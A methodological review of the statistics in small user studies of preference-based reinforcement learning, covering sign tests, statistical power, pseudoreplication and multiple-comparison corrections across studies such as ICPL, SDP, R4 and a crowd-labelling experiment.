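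If an expert takes part in the main study, researchers should say what that person knew about the task, the simulator and the method, and whether he or she was an author. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* sets a good example by listing its eight participants' expertise and plotting their results individually. Researchers should also say whether the expert knew which method each question came from, and how much the expert had practiced with each method.

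The main analysis should include only the people the study is meant to describe, usually novices. White and colleagues plotted their expert's runs separately from the novices' average. If researchers have already combined the expert's data with the novices', they should report the average advantage and its confidence interval with and without the expert. They should choose the main result before seeing the data.

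## Counting wins: ten experts and twenty voters

Researchers often summarise a small study by counting wins, such as the number of participants who trained a better agent with the new method. They can test this count with the sign test, which treats each result as a coin toss. In two recent experiments, the new method won 7 times out of 10 and 17 times out of 20. Only the second result is statistically significant, but all twenty people judged the same two videos, so it is weaker evidence about the methods than it looks.

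### Ten people, two interfaces

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Kompatscher and four colleagues compared the usual pairwise interface for collecting preferences with a groupwise one. The groupwise interface displays all the clips on a circular chart, with similar clips close together. The participant selects two groups of clips and says which group is better, and the software turns that answer into preferences between pairs of clips. It creates just enough pairs for every clip to appear at least once, so comparing five clips with three produces five preferences.

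The ten participants, all experienced in reinforcement learning, taught the one-legged Hopper to move to the right. After half an hour of training, each participant used both interfaces. With each interface, they gave feedback in seven rounds of three minutes, and the agent trained for about two minutes after each round. Each visit took roughly two hours.

The preprint describes the pairwise interface as coming first, but also says the researchers counterbalanced the order of the interfaces. The journal version mentions only the counterbalancing, so the other description was probably a mistake. The order matters because, if everyone had used the pairwise interface first, they would have had 21 minutes of practice at judging Hopper before using the new one.

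Participants produced more preferences with the groupwise interface, and their agents had higher returns on average. Ten coin tosses have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes. At least nine tosses are heads in 10 + 1 = 11 of them, so the two-sided p-value is 22/1,024, or 0.021. At least seven are heads in 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 176 of them, so the two-sided p-value is 352/1,024, or 0.34.

| Outcome | Pairwise average | Groupwise average | Groupwise wins | p-value | 95% interval for the true win rate |
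|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences in 21 minutes | 204 | 381 | 9 of 10 | 0.021 | 55% to 99.7% |
| Agent's return | 648 | 1,043 | 7 of 10 | 0.34 | 35% to 93% |

The same ten people were therefore enough to show a difference in the number of preferences, but not in the quality of the agents. The first result would remain significant after correcting for two outcomes, since doubling its p-value gives 0.043. Kompatscher and colleagues say the sample is too small to claim a significant difference between the agents.

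Seven wins out of ten is also a poor reason to think that the new interface doesn't help. With ten people, the sign test requires nine wins, because eight give a p-value of 0.11. If 70% of users would really train a better agent with the groupwise interface, the chance of at least nine wins is

10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ = 0.15

If the true win rate were 70%, a study like this one would find a significant result about one time in seven. If it were 90%, the chance would be 74%. A t-test on the returns would have somewhat more power, a little over 30% for a win rate of 70% if the differences were normally distributed.

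### Faster labelling or more labels per answer

Kompatscher and colleagues published the number of preferences that each participant gave, so readers can run tests that use the size of each difference. For participants 1 to 10, in order, the groupwise interface produced 225, 207, 52, 96, 101, 322, 138, −9, 382 and 254 more preferences than the pairwise one. The mean difference is 177 and the standard deviation is 123, so the t statistic is 177 / (123 / √10) = 4.5 and the p-value is 0.001. The Wilcoxon test gives 0.004, which is lower than the sign test's 0.021 because the only loss was also the smallest difference.

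The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is still uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 89 to 265 extra preferences, or from 44% to 130% of the pairwise average. An earlier master's thesis on the approach, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Faster Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports a gain of 71.2%, which is compatible with the later paper's 86.7% given how few people took part.

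The groupwise total includes the extra preferences that the software creates from each answer, so someone who compared two groups of five clips every 15 seconds would produce 20 preferences a minute while making only four judgements. The study shows that the groupwise interface yields more training data per minute, which is what a developer usually wants. It doesn't show that people make decisions faster, and participants found the groupwise interface harder to use.

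A preference created from a group may be less useful than one a person gave directly. The software assumes that every clip in the better group beats the clip it is paired with, although groups can overlap in quality. One wrong answer can also create several wrong preferences. Kompatscher and colleagues checked the preferences against Hopper's built-in reward and found slightly fewer errors with the groupwise interface (10.8% versus 12.8%), so overlap did not seem to be a serious problem here. They report no test of this difference.

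Their simulations suggest that the choice of groups matters. When every method had the same number of preferences, agents did worse with groups chosen by the software than with ordinary pairs (p = 0.035). When a simulated user chose the groups, agents did better than with ordinary pairs, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.078).

The human results also show that more preferences don't guarantee a better agent. Three participants trained a worse agent with the groupwise interface, but only one gave fewer preferences with it, so at least two gave more preferences and still ended up with a worse agent. Kompatscher and colleagues suggest that some participants gave less valuable feedback with the new interface, which takes skill and effort to use well. An unlucky random seed could also explain the worse agents, since each person trained only one agent per interface.

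### How much better the agents were

The average return was 61% higher with the groupwise interface, a difference of 395 points. Kompatscher and colleagues do not give each participant's returns, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval directly. The simulations with Hopper allow a rough estimate. Across five runs, the standard deviation was 471 points with pairwise comparison and 443 with the interactive groupwise method. If the human runs varied as much, and a person's two runs were independent, the differences would have a standard deviation of √(471² + 443²), or 647 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average benefit would then be

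395 ± 2.262 × 647 / √10 = 395 ± 463

or −68 to 858 points. As a percentage of the pairwise average, that is anything from a 10% loss to a 132% gain.

A single run also strongly influenced the average. The best agent trained with the groupwise interface scored over 2,500, about a quarter of the total for all ten, while the other nine averaged at most 881. The person who trained the best agent also had the second-highest score with the pairwise interface, so leaving that person out would presumably lower both averages. This illustrates why the study needed a paired design.

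The four best agents in the study all came from the groupwise interface, which sounds more impressive than seven wins out of ten. Four different people trained them, since each person trained only one agent with that interface. If the interfaces were equally good, each of these people would have been equally likely to get their high score with either one, and the chance that all four got it with the same interface would be 2/2⁴, or 0.125. Even this overstates the evidence, because nobody had planned to look at the top four.

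A reader could easily miss this uncertainty in the publicity. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a press release from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), begins by claiming that the research improves a popular method by 60%. Further down, it says the robots performed "up to 60% better" and that the number of test subjects was limited. But 60% is roughly the average gain, not the maximum, and it is the result for which the researchers claim no significance.

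The paper's abstract instead gives a gain of 69%, which comes from simulations and is significant (p = 0.009). The test pooled 30 runs per method, five on each of six tasks. The simulated user chose which groups to compare using their true returns, so that the comparisons covered the whole range from bad to good, whereas a person can only estimate quality by watching clips. The simulations are useful evidence that well-chosen comparisons can help, but they can't show how often people will choose well.

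### Twenty votes on one pair of videos

In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested a method in which a language model writes the reward function as computer code. In each round, the language model writes six versions, and the program trains an agent with each. A person watches videos of the six agents and picks the best and the worst. The language model then receives the code for both, along with training records, and writes six new versions.

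Picking the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and picking the worst of the remaining five takes four. After five rounds, choosing the overall winner from the five favourites takes four more. The total is 5 × 9 + 4 = 49. That is very few comparisons, but the person has to wait several hours between rounds, and a full experiment took two to three days. This helps to explain why only seven volunteers trained agents.

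Five of the seven worked on existing benchmark tasks, such as making a simulated humanoid run. On all five tasks, the best agent trained with their feedback outscored the best agent from OpenLoop, a baseline in which the language model gets no feedback. Yu and colleagues count only three as improvements, presumably because the other two differences were small. On the running task, for example, the scores were 8.39 and 8.31, with standard deviations of 0.53 and 1.63.

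Each of these scores is the highest from five experiments, so each task provides only one comparison, between the best runs. Even five wins on five tasks would not be significant, and three wins out of five would be no evidence. The description of the experiment is unclear about whether the five experiments on a task came from five people or one, so the standard deviations may not include differences between people.

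The other two volunteers worked on a new task, making a humanoid jump like a real person. This task has no built-in reward, and a simple measure such as height off the ground would not have worked well. The most common behaviour was to lift one leg and push off with the other, which gets the robot into the air but looks nothing like a human jump. In the run that Yu and colleagues describe, the volunteer did not choose this behaviour in the first round and instead picked a robot that seemed to be trying to use both legs, although it never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped.

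To compare this result with the baseline, Yu and colleagues recruited 20 more volunteers. Each watched one ICPL video and one OpenLoop video in random order and picked the better one. The ICPL video won 17 votes. If the two videos were equally appealing, the chance of at least 17 votes for one or the other would be

2 × (1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 0.003

The 95% confidence interval for the share of viewers who prefer the ICPL video runs from 62% to 97%. Twenty voters were plenty for this question. The interval applies to people like the voters, who were 23 to 28 years old and mostly graduate students, but there is little reason to think older viewers have a very different idea of what a human jump looks like.

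### What the vote can generalise to

A developer choosing a method wants to know how good the next agent trained with it will be, and the vote is much less informative about that. The sample included 20 viewers but only one trained agent per method, and showing the same two videos to more people would not increase the number of agents.

Yu and colleagues ran OpenLoop five times, with 36 reward functions each time, and a volunteer picked the best video from all five experiments. The baseline therefore had 180 chances to produce a good jump, so the choice of videos was not obviously unfair to it. For ICPL, the paper describes "a trial that successfully evolved a human-like jump", which leaves open whether other trials failed. If researchers show only a successful trial, the vote can't measure how often the method succeeds.

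Choosing the videos at random would still leave a serious problem. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each produces a natural jump half the time and a clumsy one otherwise. Nine out of ten viewers prefer a natural jump to a clumsy one, and viewers split evenly when both jumps are of the same kind. A researcher trains one agent with each method and asks 20 people to vote.

Half the time, one agent jumps naturally and the other clumsily, and the vote is significant (at least 15 of the 20 votes go to the same video) in 99% of cases. The other half of the time, the agents are equally good, and the vote is significant in 4% of cases. Although the methods are identical, the overall chance of a significant result is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.04, or about 52%. With 200 voters, it would still be just over half.

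In Kompatscher and colleagues' study, each session involved a different person and two newly trained agents, so the seven wins out of ten reflect variation in both people and training. The confidence interval is wide, from 35% to 93%, but it describes what a new user with similar experience could expect. The narrower interval from the ICPL vote describes only how a new viewer would judge the same two videos.

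### Spreading the voters over more agents

The remedy is to train several agents independently with each method and divide the voters among them. Let A be the number of pairs of agents, each with one new agent per method, and V the number of voters per pair. Write σ for the standard deviation, from one pair to the next, of the share of viewers who prefer the new method's agent. If the methods are equally good on average and each person votes once, the standard error of the overall vote share is

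√(σ² / A + (0.25 − σ²) / (A × V))

The first term is the variation between agents, which falls only as researchers train more agents, and the second is the variation between voters. In the example of natural and clumsy jumps, the share is 90% for a quarter of pairs, 10% for another quarter and 50% for the rest, so σ is 0.28.

| Pairs of agents | Voters per pair | Total votes | Standard error of the vote share |
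|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 30 percentage points |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 28 percentage points |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 16 percentage points |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 13 percentage points |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11 percentage points |

Spreading 20 votes over five pairs instead of one cuts the error almost in half, whereas collecting ten times as many votes on a single pair barely changes it. If 20 voters each judged a different pair, every vote would be an independent comparison of the two methods, and 17 wins out of 20 would be strong evidence that ICPL usually produces a more convincing jump than OpenLoop.

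With several voters per pair, the unit of analysis should be the pair of agents. Researchers can calculate the share of votes that the new method won in each pair and test whether these shares average above 50%. Pooling all the votes as if they were independent would bring back the false positives. A sign test on pairs needs at least six of them, just as a sign test on people does.

Training twenty ICPL agents would take a lot of work, since a person has to guide each one for two to three days. If the researchers instead trained six agents with each method, every voter could watch all six pairs in a few minutes, and almost all the uncertainty would come from the agents. The researchers should also decide beforehand which video to use from each run, such as the one the volunteer chose at the end, and include the runs that failed.

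Yu and colleagues acknowledge that so few participants may not represent the full range of human preferences. They don't mention the number of agents, although they could have shown more with almost no extra work. OpenLoop had already run five times, and two volunteers had worked on the jump. If both volunteers finished, their two ICPL agents and the five OpenLoop agents would have made ten pairings, with two voters for each. These pairings would not have been independent, because each ICPL agent would have appeared in five of them, but the votes would have shown whether the other volunteer's agent also beat the baseline.

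## Significant results from six to twelve participants

Two experiments from a University of Alberta laboratory report significant results with six to twelve people per task. Muslimani and Taylor ran one of them to test a method called SDP. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, which they also co-authored, describes the other, a test of a method called R4. The appendices contain enough numbers to work out most of what the researchers tested, which sometimes differs from what the main text describes.

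### Sixteen people and a pretrained reward model

Sub-optimal data pre-training (SDP) takes recordings of an agent performing poorly, labels every time step with a reward of zero, and trains the reward model on them before people give any preferences. The agent also learns from these recordings, then acts for a while so that the first clips people see show new behavior.

Seven people used SDP and PEBBLE on the pendulum task, with a budget of 40 answers, and twelve used them on the cart task, with a budget of 48. Three people did both tasks. Each participant trained one agent per method. Muslimani and Taylor do not say which method participants used first or whether they knew which agent they were training.

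On both tasks, SDP was significantly better "in terms of either final performance or AUC" (the area under the learning curve). The paper plots the scores but gives no exact p-values or effect sizes for this comparison.

Readers can still put a lower limit on the effects. In their simulated experiments, Muslimani and Taylor used Welch's t-test, which compares two separate groups whose scores may vary by different amounts. They reported one-sided p-values for these experiments without saying so. On the simulated cart task, for example, PEBBLE averaged 226 points without SDP and 534 with it. The published p-value of 0.007 matches a one-sided test, while a two-sided test gives 0.013.

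If the human results were tested with the same one-sided test, the two averages had to differ by at least about 0.95 standard deviations of the scores to be significant with seven people, and 0.70 with twelve. A two-sided test would have required differences of about 1.17 and 0.85. SDP's observed advantage was therefore large on at least one outcome per task, but the two-sided p-value could be as high as 0.10.

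### Two methods trained on the same ratings

R4 learns from ratings, like White and colleagues' method, but uses only the order of the rating classes. It repeatedly draws one clip from each class, ranks these clips by their predicted total reward, and adjusts the reward model until the ranks match the ratings.

The user study compared R4 with White and colleagues' method and had eight participants. Seven rated prerecorded clips of Reacher, a robot arm that has to move its tip to a target, and six rated prerecorded clips of Hopper, so five did both. The Reacher participants rated 159 clips each, and the Hopper participants rated 115 each. The researchers drew 100 of those ratings at random to train a reward model, then trained an agent on that model. They repeated the whole process five times to allow for chance in training. R4 had a significantly higher final return and area under the curve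 on both tasks, with every p-value below 0.006.

Training both methods on the same ratings, as Kim and colleagues did with their own labels, prevents practice or bias from favouring one method. If a participant is tired or has misunderstood the task, both methods get the same bad data. Sharing the ratings also means that researchers need only one session per person for each task.

However, a study with recorded clips does not test live training, in which a method that learns badly at the start may keep producing clips that are hard to judge. The user study also did not test the rules that R4 uses in live training to choose clips and to ask more questions early on. The recorded clips probably showed better behaviour than a live agent would produce at first. In the paper's simulated experiments with recorded clips, the recorded agent had learned from the task's built-in reward.

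The rating scale may also have favoured R4. Participants chose how many classes to use, could add a new one partway through, and used more than six on average. In the paper's simulations, the older method's performance depended heavily on the number of classes, while R4's did not. Working with any scale is an advantage if users want to choose their own, but the gap might be smaller if everyone used a scale that suited the older method, and recruiting more participants would not show whether it is.

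A method can improve significantly on an older one and still produce poor agents. On Reacher, where returns are negative and higher is better, agents trained with R4 ended with an average return of −27.7, compared with −44.6 for the older method. R4's agents were still worse than the average clip that people had rated, which had a return of −13.3, and the older method's agents were about as bad as the worst clip.

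### Seven people with five runs each

Repeating the training five times per person takes more computing time but no extra labelling. It reduces the error from randomness in training, but not the error from differences between people.

Suppose the true benefit has a variance of 1 between people, and chance in training adds a variance of 1 to each pair of runs (one run with each method). With seven people and one pair each, the standard error is √(1/7 + 1/7), or 0.53. Five pairs each reduce it to √(1/7 + 1/35), or 0.41. Fourteen people with one pair each reduce it further, to √(1/14 + 1/14), or 0.38, with 14 pairs of runs instead of 35. With seven people, the standard error could not fall below 0.38 however many runs were added.

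The extra runs become harmful if researchers count them as extra people, a mistake known as pseudoreplication. With both variances equal to 1, two results from the same person have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average over 35 such results is then larger than that of 35 independent results by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3

A test that treats the results as independent therefore uses a standard error that is too small by a factor of √3, or 1.73. The result counts as significant when the average is at least 1.96 of these standard errors from zero, which is only 1.13 true standard errors. If the methods are equally good, this happens about 26% of the time instead of 5%.

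The R4 user study avoided this mistake. Its appendix gives the mean, standard deviation and t statistic for each method, and these fit only a sample size of six per method. On Hopper, the average final returns were 1,410 and 724, with standard deviations of 239 and 364. The standard deviations were calculated with n rather than n − 1 as the divisor, so with six values per method the standard error of the difference is √((239² + 364²) / 5), or 195 points. The t statistic is then 686 / 195 = 3.52, which matches the published value. With all 30 runs per method, it would have been about 8.5. The researchers evidently averaged each person's five runs and ran the test on the six averages for each method.

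The Reacher test is less clear, because seven people rated the task but the published statistics fit five values per method. Either the test left out two people, or the five values are the five repetitions of training, each averaged over all the participants. In the second case, the test would account for chance variation in training but not for differences between people.

The table uses these sample sizes. Here d is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each method, because the researchers used an unpaired test.

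| Task and outcome | R4 | Older method | Difference (95% interval) | d | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, final return | −27.7 | −44.6 | 17.0 (6.9 to 27.1) | 2.5 | 0.0047 |
| Reacher, area under curve | −14,841 | −23,085 | 8,200 (3,100 to 13,400) | 2.3 | 0.0059 |
| Hopper, final return | 1,410 | 724 | 686 (252 to 1,120) | 2.0 | 0.0055 |
| Hopper, area under curve | 213,166 | 105,723 | 107,000 (54,000 to 161,000) | 2.6 | 0.0012 |

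These are very large effects. If the true d were 2, an unpaired test with six people per method would have about 88% power, so significant results from such a small study are not suspicious. The intervals are wide, though. On Hopper, R4's true advantage in final return could plausibly be 250 points or over 1,100.

The same paper's simulated experiments with live training do seem to involve pseudoreplication. Each method had five runs, and the p-values for area under the curve are consistent with five values per method. But the p-values for final return are consistent with 50 values per method, presumably ten scores from each run. Scores from the same trained agent aren't independent, just as agents trained by the same person aren't. On a simulated walking task, R4 averaged 737 points and QPA, another PbRL algorithm, averaged 627, with a p-value of 0.005. Five values per method with the same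 standard deviations would give a p-value of about 0.43. The correct p-value could be lower, because averaging the ten scores from each run would remove some of the variation, but the published one is much too low if scores from the same run are similar. For area under the curve, the same comparison has a p-value of 0.65.

### What an unpaired test loses

Muslimani and Taylor call their design "between-subjects", which normally means that each person uses only one method. Their participants each used both methods, so the design was paired (or "within-subjects"). The label suggests that they used an unpaired test, as they did in their simulations.

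If scores with the two methods have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of r, a person's difference has a variance of

s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂

An unpaired test leaves out the last term. If people who train a good agent with one method also tend to train a good one with the other, r is positive and the unpaired test overestimates the noise. The table shows the effect for twelve people, the number on the cart task, assuming a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations of the scores and a two-sided test at the 5% level.

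| Correlation between a person's two scores | Power, paired test | Power, unpaired test | False positives, unpaired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 47% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 46% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 45% | below 0.1% |

With no correlation, the paired test has slightly less power because it estimates the noise from only twelve differences. With a correlation of 0.5 or more, the unpaired test loses much of the benefit of having each person use both methods.

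The unpaired test also gives fewer false positives than it should. Treating the design as between-subjects therefore probably made it harder for SDP to reach significance, and is no reason to doubt the results. This might explain why Muslimani and Taylor claim an improvement in "either" outcome instead of both. They could redo the analysis in minutes, since they have both scores for every participant.

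The R4 researchers also used an unpaired test on paired data. They do not publish each person's score with both methods, but the Hopper result would be significant in a paired test with any correlation between the scores, provided that the differences roughly follow a bell curve. The least favourable correlation is −1, where everyone who does well with one method does badly with the other. The standard deviation of the differences in area under the curve would then be the sum of the two methods' standard deviations, or about 82,800 after correcting for the small sample. The t statistic would be 107,442 / (82,800 / √6) = 3.18, and the p-value 0.025. With a more realistic correlation of 0.5, the p-value would be 0.0016.

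### Two outcomes and two tasks

The false-positive rate rises above 5% if a significant result on either final return or area under the curve counts as a success. For example, the rate is about 8% if the two test statistics have a correlation of 0.8.

The claim for SDP is stronger than this suggests because there were improvements on both tasks. If SDP were no better than PEBBLE, the chance of a significant result in its favour on at least one outcome would be less than 10% for each task and less than 1% for both. This treats the tasks as independent, which is not quite right, since three people did both. SDP therefore probably has some benefit, but the evidence is weaker that it helps on either task alone or improves any particular outcome.

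The simplest way to allow for several tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With two outcomes and a 5% level, each p-value must be below 0.025 to count as significant. The chance of any false positive is then at most 5%, however closely the outcomes are related.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's, never finds fewer significant results, and sometimes finds more. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With k tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/k, the next below 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, and the researcher stops at the first one that fails. Suppose the p-values for two outcomes are 0.02 and 0.04. Under Bonferroni, each must be below 0.025, so only the first is significant. Under Holm, the first must be below 0.025 but the second only has to be below 0.05, so both are significant. There is little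 reason to prefer Bonferroni except that it is easier to explain.

The R4 user study has four tests, so its Bonferroni cut-off is 0.0125. All four results remain significant under either correction, since the largest p-value is 0.0059. Muslimani and Taylor's results can't be checked this way without their p-values, because a p-value of 0.01 would pass the correction for two outcomes but 0.04 would not.

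A correction makes more difference to the R4 paper's simulated experiments with recorded clips. The researchers report that R4 beat the older method on only one of the two outcomes in each of the three tasks.

| Simulated task | p-value, final return | p-value, area under curve |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Balancing a double pendulum | 0.311 | 0.002 |
| Running (Half Cheetah) | 0.067 | 0.015 |

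If researchers correct for the two outcomes within each task, the Reacher result is no longer significant. If they correct for all six tests, only the double pendulum result remains significant, because 0.002 is below 0.05/6 but 0.015 is above Holm's next cut-off of 0.05/5. R4 had the better average in all six rows of results, so it may well be better on all three tasks, but five runs per method do not establish an improvement on each one.

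For the simulated experiments with live training, the researchers did use a Bonferroni correction. They compared R4 with four other algorithms on each task, so they lowered the significance cut-off to 0.0125. They did not also correct for testing two outcomes; doing so would have lowered it to 0.00625. How many tests to count together is a judgement call. A reader who wants to know whether R4 beats one particular algorithm on one task needs a correction less than someone who searches the whole table for successes.

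### Gender, age and education

Muslimani and Taylor also report that SDP's performance did not differ significantly by gender, age, education or background in computer science, which they call "particularly encouraging" for non-experts. But dividing seven or twelve people into groups leaves very few in each. The paper does not give the group sizes, but readers can work them out by finding the split that reproduces the published p-values.

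The table shows the area under the curve for agents trained with SDP, with 95% intervals from Welch's method. A positive difference means the second group did better.

| Task | Groups (people) | Averages | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | Women (6), men (6) | 8,720 and 11,770 | 3,050 | −1,600 to 7,700 |
| Cart | Aged 18–30 (10), 50–70 (2) | 10,110 and 10,923 | 810 | −3,100 to 4,700 |
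| Cart | High school (2), degree (10) | 6,248 and 11,045 | 4,800 | −32,000 to 42,000 |
| Pendulum | Women (3), men (4) | 8,587 and 10,135 | 1,550 | −7,200 to 10,300 |
| Pendulum | Aged 18–30 (4), 50–70 (3) | 8,619 and 10,608 | 1,990 | −9,400 to 13,400 |
| Pendulum | High school (2), degree (5) | 7,678 and 10,189 | 2,510 | −9,000 to 14,000 |

The most precise comparison of equal groups is between women and men on the cart task. The men's agents scored 35% higher on average, but the interval runs from a small advantage for women to men's agents scoring nearly twice as high. The data therefore don't establish that gender makes a difference, but they don't rule out a large one. Even with six people in each group, a two-sided t-test has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 1.8 standard deviations. With two people in one group and ten in the other, the difference must be at least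 about 2.4 standard deviations.

The interval for education on the cart task is very wide because only two participants had no degree. Their average and published interval imply individual scores of about 2,500 and 10,000. Welch's method estimates each group's variation separately, and two scores are too few for a reliable estimate. A standard t-test, which assumes that both groups vary equally, gives a narrower interval of −900 to 10,500. That still includes a difference of almost 10,000 points, which is close to the overall average score.

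The published intervals leave out most of this uncertainty. They extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, a rule for large samples, and they use standard deviations that are too low for small groups. On the cart task, the paper gives 6,248 ± 5,186 for the two people without a degree, but the correct 95% interval is about nine times as wide.

The p-values are also misleading, because these tests were one-sided too. On the pendulum task, the two people without a degree were apparently the same two who had no background in computer science, since the averages are identical apart from rounding. But the paper gives a p-value of 0.258 for background and 0.742 for education. These add up to 1, as they would if the two tests compared the same groups in opposite directions. A two-sided test gives 0.52 for both.

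A one-sided test can detect a difference in only one direction. On the cart task, participants with a degree trained agents that scored 77% higher, yet the published p-value is 0.794 because the test was for higher scores among participants without a degree. The two-sided p-value is about 0.41, which is still not significant. But researchers with no reason to expect a difference in a particular direction should use a two-sided test.

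All of these tests compare only SDP scores, so they do not test for an interaction between method and background. To test for one, Muslimani and Taylor would have to compare SDP's average advantage over PEBBLE between the groups. Their paired data would allow this, but the groups would be just as small.

Individual scores are better evidence that non-experts can train a good agent with SDP. On the cart task, the two participants without a computer science background used 48 answers each to train agents with final returns of about 620 and 670, while the other ten participants averaged 614.

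## Fifty labellers for every comparison

A study can recruit thousands of people and still reveal little about how results differ from one person to the next. For *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) collected answers from 2,033 people in 46 countries, with 50 people judging each pair of clips. No participant trained an agent alone, because each agent learned from the crowd's combined judgements.

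To test whether simulated teachers are a fair substitute for people, the researchers trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. Training lasted 500,000 steps, with ten rounds of questions in the first 190,000. In each round, the crowd judged 200 pairs of clips, and the reward model learned from 100. Each pair's label was the most common answer, which could be either clip or a tie. The researchers dropped pairs for which most people answered "cannot tell".

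The table gives normalised returns, meaning an agent's score divided by that of an agent trained directly on the built-in reward for the same time. The first two rows come from a separate test, in which the reward model learned from one round of answers and the agent then trained for 20,000 steps.

| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round only | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
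| | Simulated | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Up to the last round | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| All of training | Human | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| | Simulated | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

After the first round, agents trained on human labels did better than agents trained on simulated labels, possibly because people could call two equally bad clips a tie, which the simulated teacher never did. Over all ten rounds, the two groups of agents did about equally well on average. After the last round, the agents trained on simulated labels did better, especially at standing.

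Metcalf and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences. They print a number in brackets beside each return, which readers could easily mistake for the spread across the ten random seeds. For standing with simulated labels, it is 0.19 up to the last round, 0.03 afterwards and 0.21 for all of training. If these were standard deviations across seeds, the last could be at most 0.38 × 0.19 + 0.62 × 0.03 = 0.09, since the two stages make up 38% and 62% of training. But they fit the variation in the return over time:

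√(0.38 × 0.19² + 0.62 × 0.03² + 0.38 × 0.62 × (0.96 − 0.60)²) = 0.21

The same formula reproduces the other five values to within 0.01. The numbers therefore mostly reflect how much the agents improved during training, and readers can't use them to test the difference between human and simulated labels.

### What a majority vote adds and removes

Suppose each person picks the better of two clips 60% of the time, and people make mistakes independently. With 50 voters, the better clip wins outright 90% of the time and ties 4% of the time. The table gives results for other levels of accuracy.

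| Chance that one person picks the better clip | Majority right | Tie | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6% | 4% | 90% |
| 50% | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| 60% | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A crowd can therefore produce almost perfect labels from mediocre individual answers, but this is an inefficient way to train an agent. If people are right 70% of the time, one answer carries 0.12 bits of information, and the verdict of 50 people on one pair carries just under 1 bit. The same 50 answers spread over 50 different pairs would carry up to 6 bits.

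Precise labels are also not always the most useful. In one test, Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on the 100 pairs that people agreed on most. These agents scored 0.55 at standing and 0.56 at walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for agents trained on randomly chosen pairs. Pairs with high agreement are probably easy ones from which the reward model learns little.

Voting makes shared mistakes more common. If only 40% of people choose correctly on a misleading kind of clip, the majority vote of fifty labellers is wrong 90% of the time.

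Majority voting also hides real differences of opinion. Suppose 60% of people prefer a smooth walk and 40% a fast one, and nobody makes mistakes. When a smooth clip is compared with a fast one, the smooth clip wins the vote 90% of the time. The result would be the same if everyone preferred smooth walking but often chose wrongly. The agent learns to walk smoothly, and 40% of people get an agent they don't want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says more generally that ignoring differences between labellers can bias the learned reward and produce agents that suit the intended users poorly.

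### Ten seeds but one crowd

The ten seeds in the study used samples of the same human labels, not labels from ten separate crowds. After each round, Metcalf and colleagues made ten versions of the labels, each a random sample of 100 of the 200 pairs. Any two versions share about 50 pairs (100 × 100 / 200), or slightly more if the researchers had dropped some pairs.

The total number of answers confirms that the seeds shared their questions. Participants gave about 281,000 answers, an average of 138 each. This is close to the 300,000 needed to ask 50 people about 200 pairs in each of ten rounds on three tasks. A separate set of questions for each seed would have needed about 3 million.

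The variation between seeds therefore shows the effect of chance in training and in the choice of pairs, but not what would happen if a new crowd guided a new agent from the start. Each task provides one observation on that question. Simulated labels did better on all three tasks over the whole of training, but if the two kinds of labels were equally good and the tasks independent, one kind or the other would do better on all three a quarter of the time.

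A second crowd of 50 would probably give much the same answers on the same clips, except where opinion was evenly split. A single user might give very different answers, and the study doesn't measure how different an agent trained on them would be. The data might have allowed a rough estimate, because the average participant gave more answers than each student in the RIME experiment gave to teach a backflip, although these answers may have been spread over several tasks and stages of training.

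### Six people, separately and pooled

In a pilot study reported in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), six people each compared 100 pairs of recorded clips to teach an agent to reach a goal in a maze. Each reward model learned from only 15 answers, drawn either from one person's 100 or from the pool of 600.

The researchers tried five ways of choosing the 15 questions. One was random, and the other four selected questions about which the reward model was uncertain. These four measured uncertainty using either several reward models (an ensemble) or a single one with parts randomly switched off (dropout), then chose questions by either disagreement between the predictions or expected information gain. An agent trained on the built-in reward scored 134.6.

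| How the 15 answers were chosen | Average for six people | Range | Pooled | People whose agent the pooled one beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 119.7 | 116.3 to 123.2 | 122.5 | 5 of 6 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 117.8 | 114.4 to 122.0 | 122.6 | 6 of 6 |
| Ensemble, information gain | 116.8 | 109.3 to 122.5 | 103.6 | 0 of 6 |
| Dropout, disagreement | 105.8 | 93.7 to 113.0 | 106.2 | 2 of 6 |
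| Dropout, information gain | 109.6 | 101.1 to 116.9 | 106.9 | 1 of 6 |

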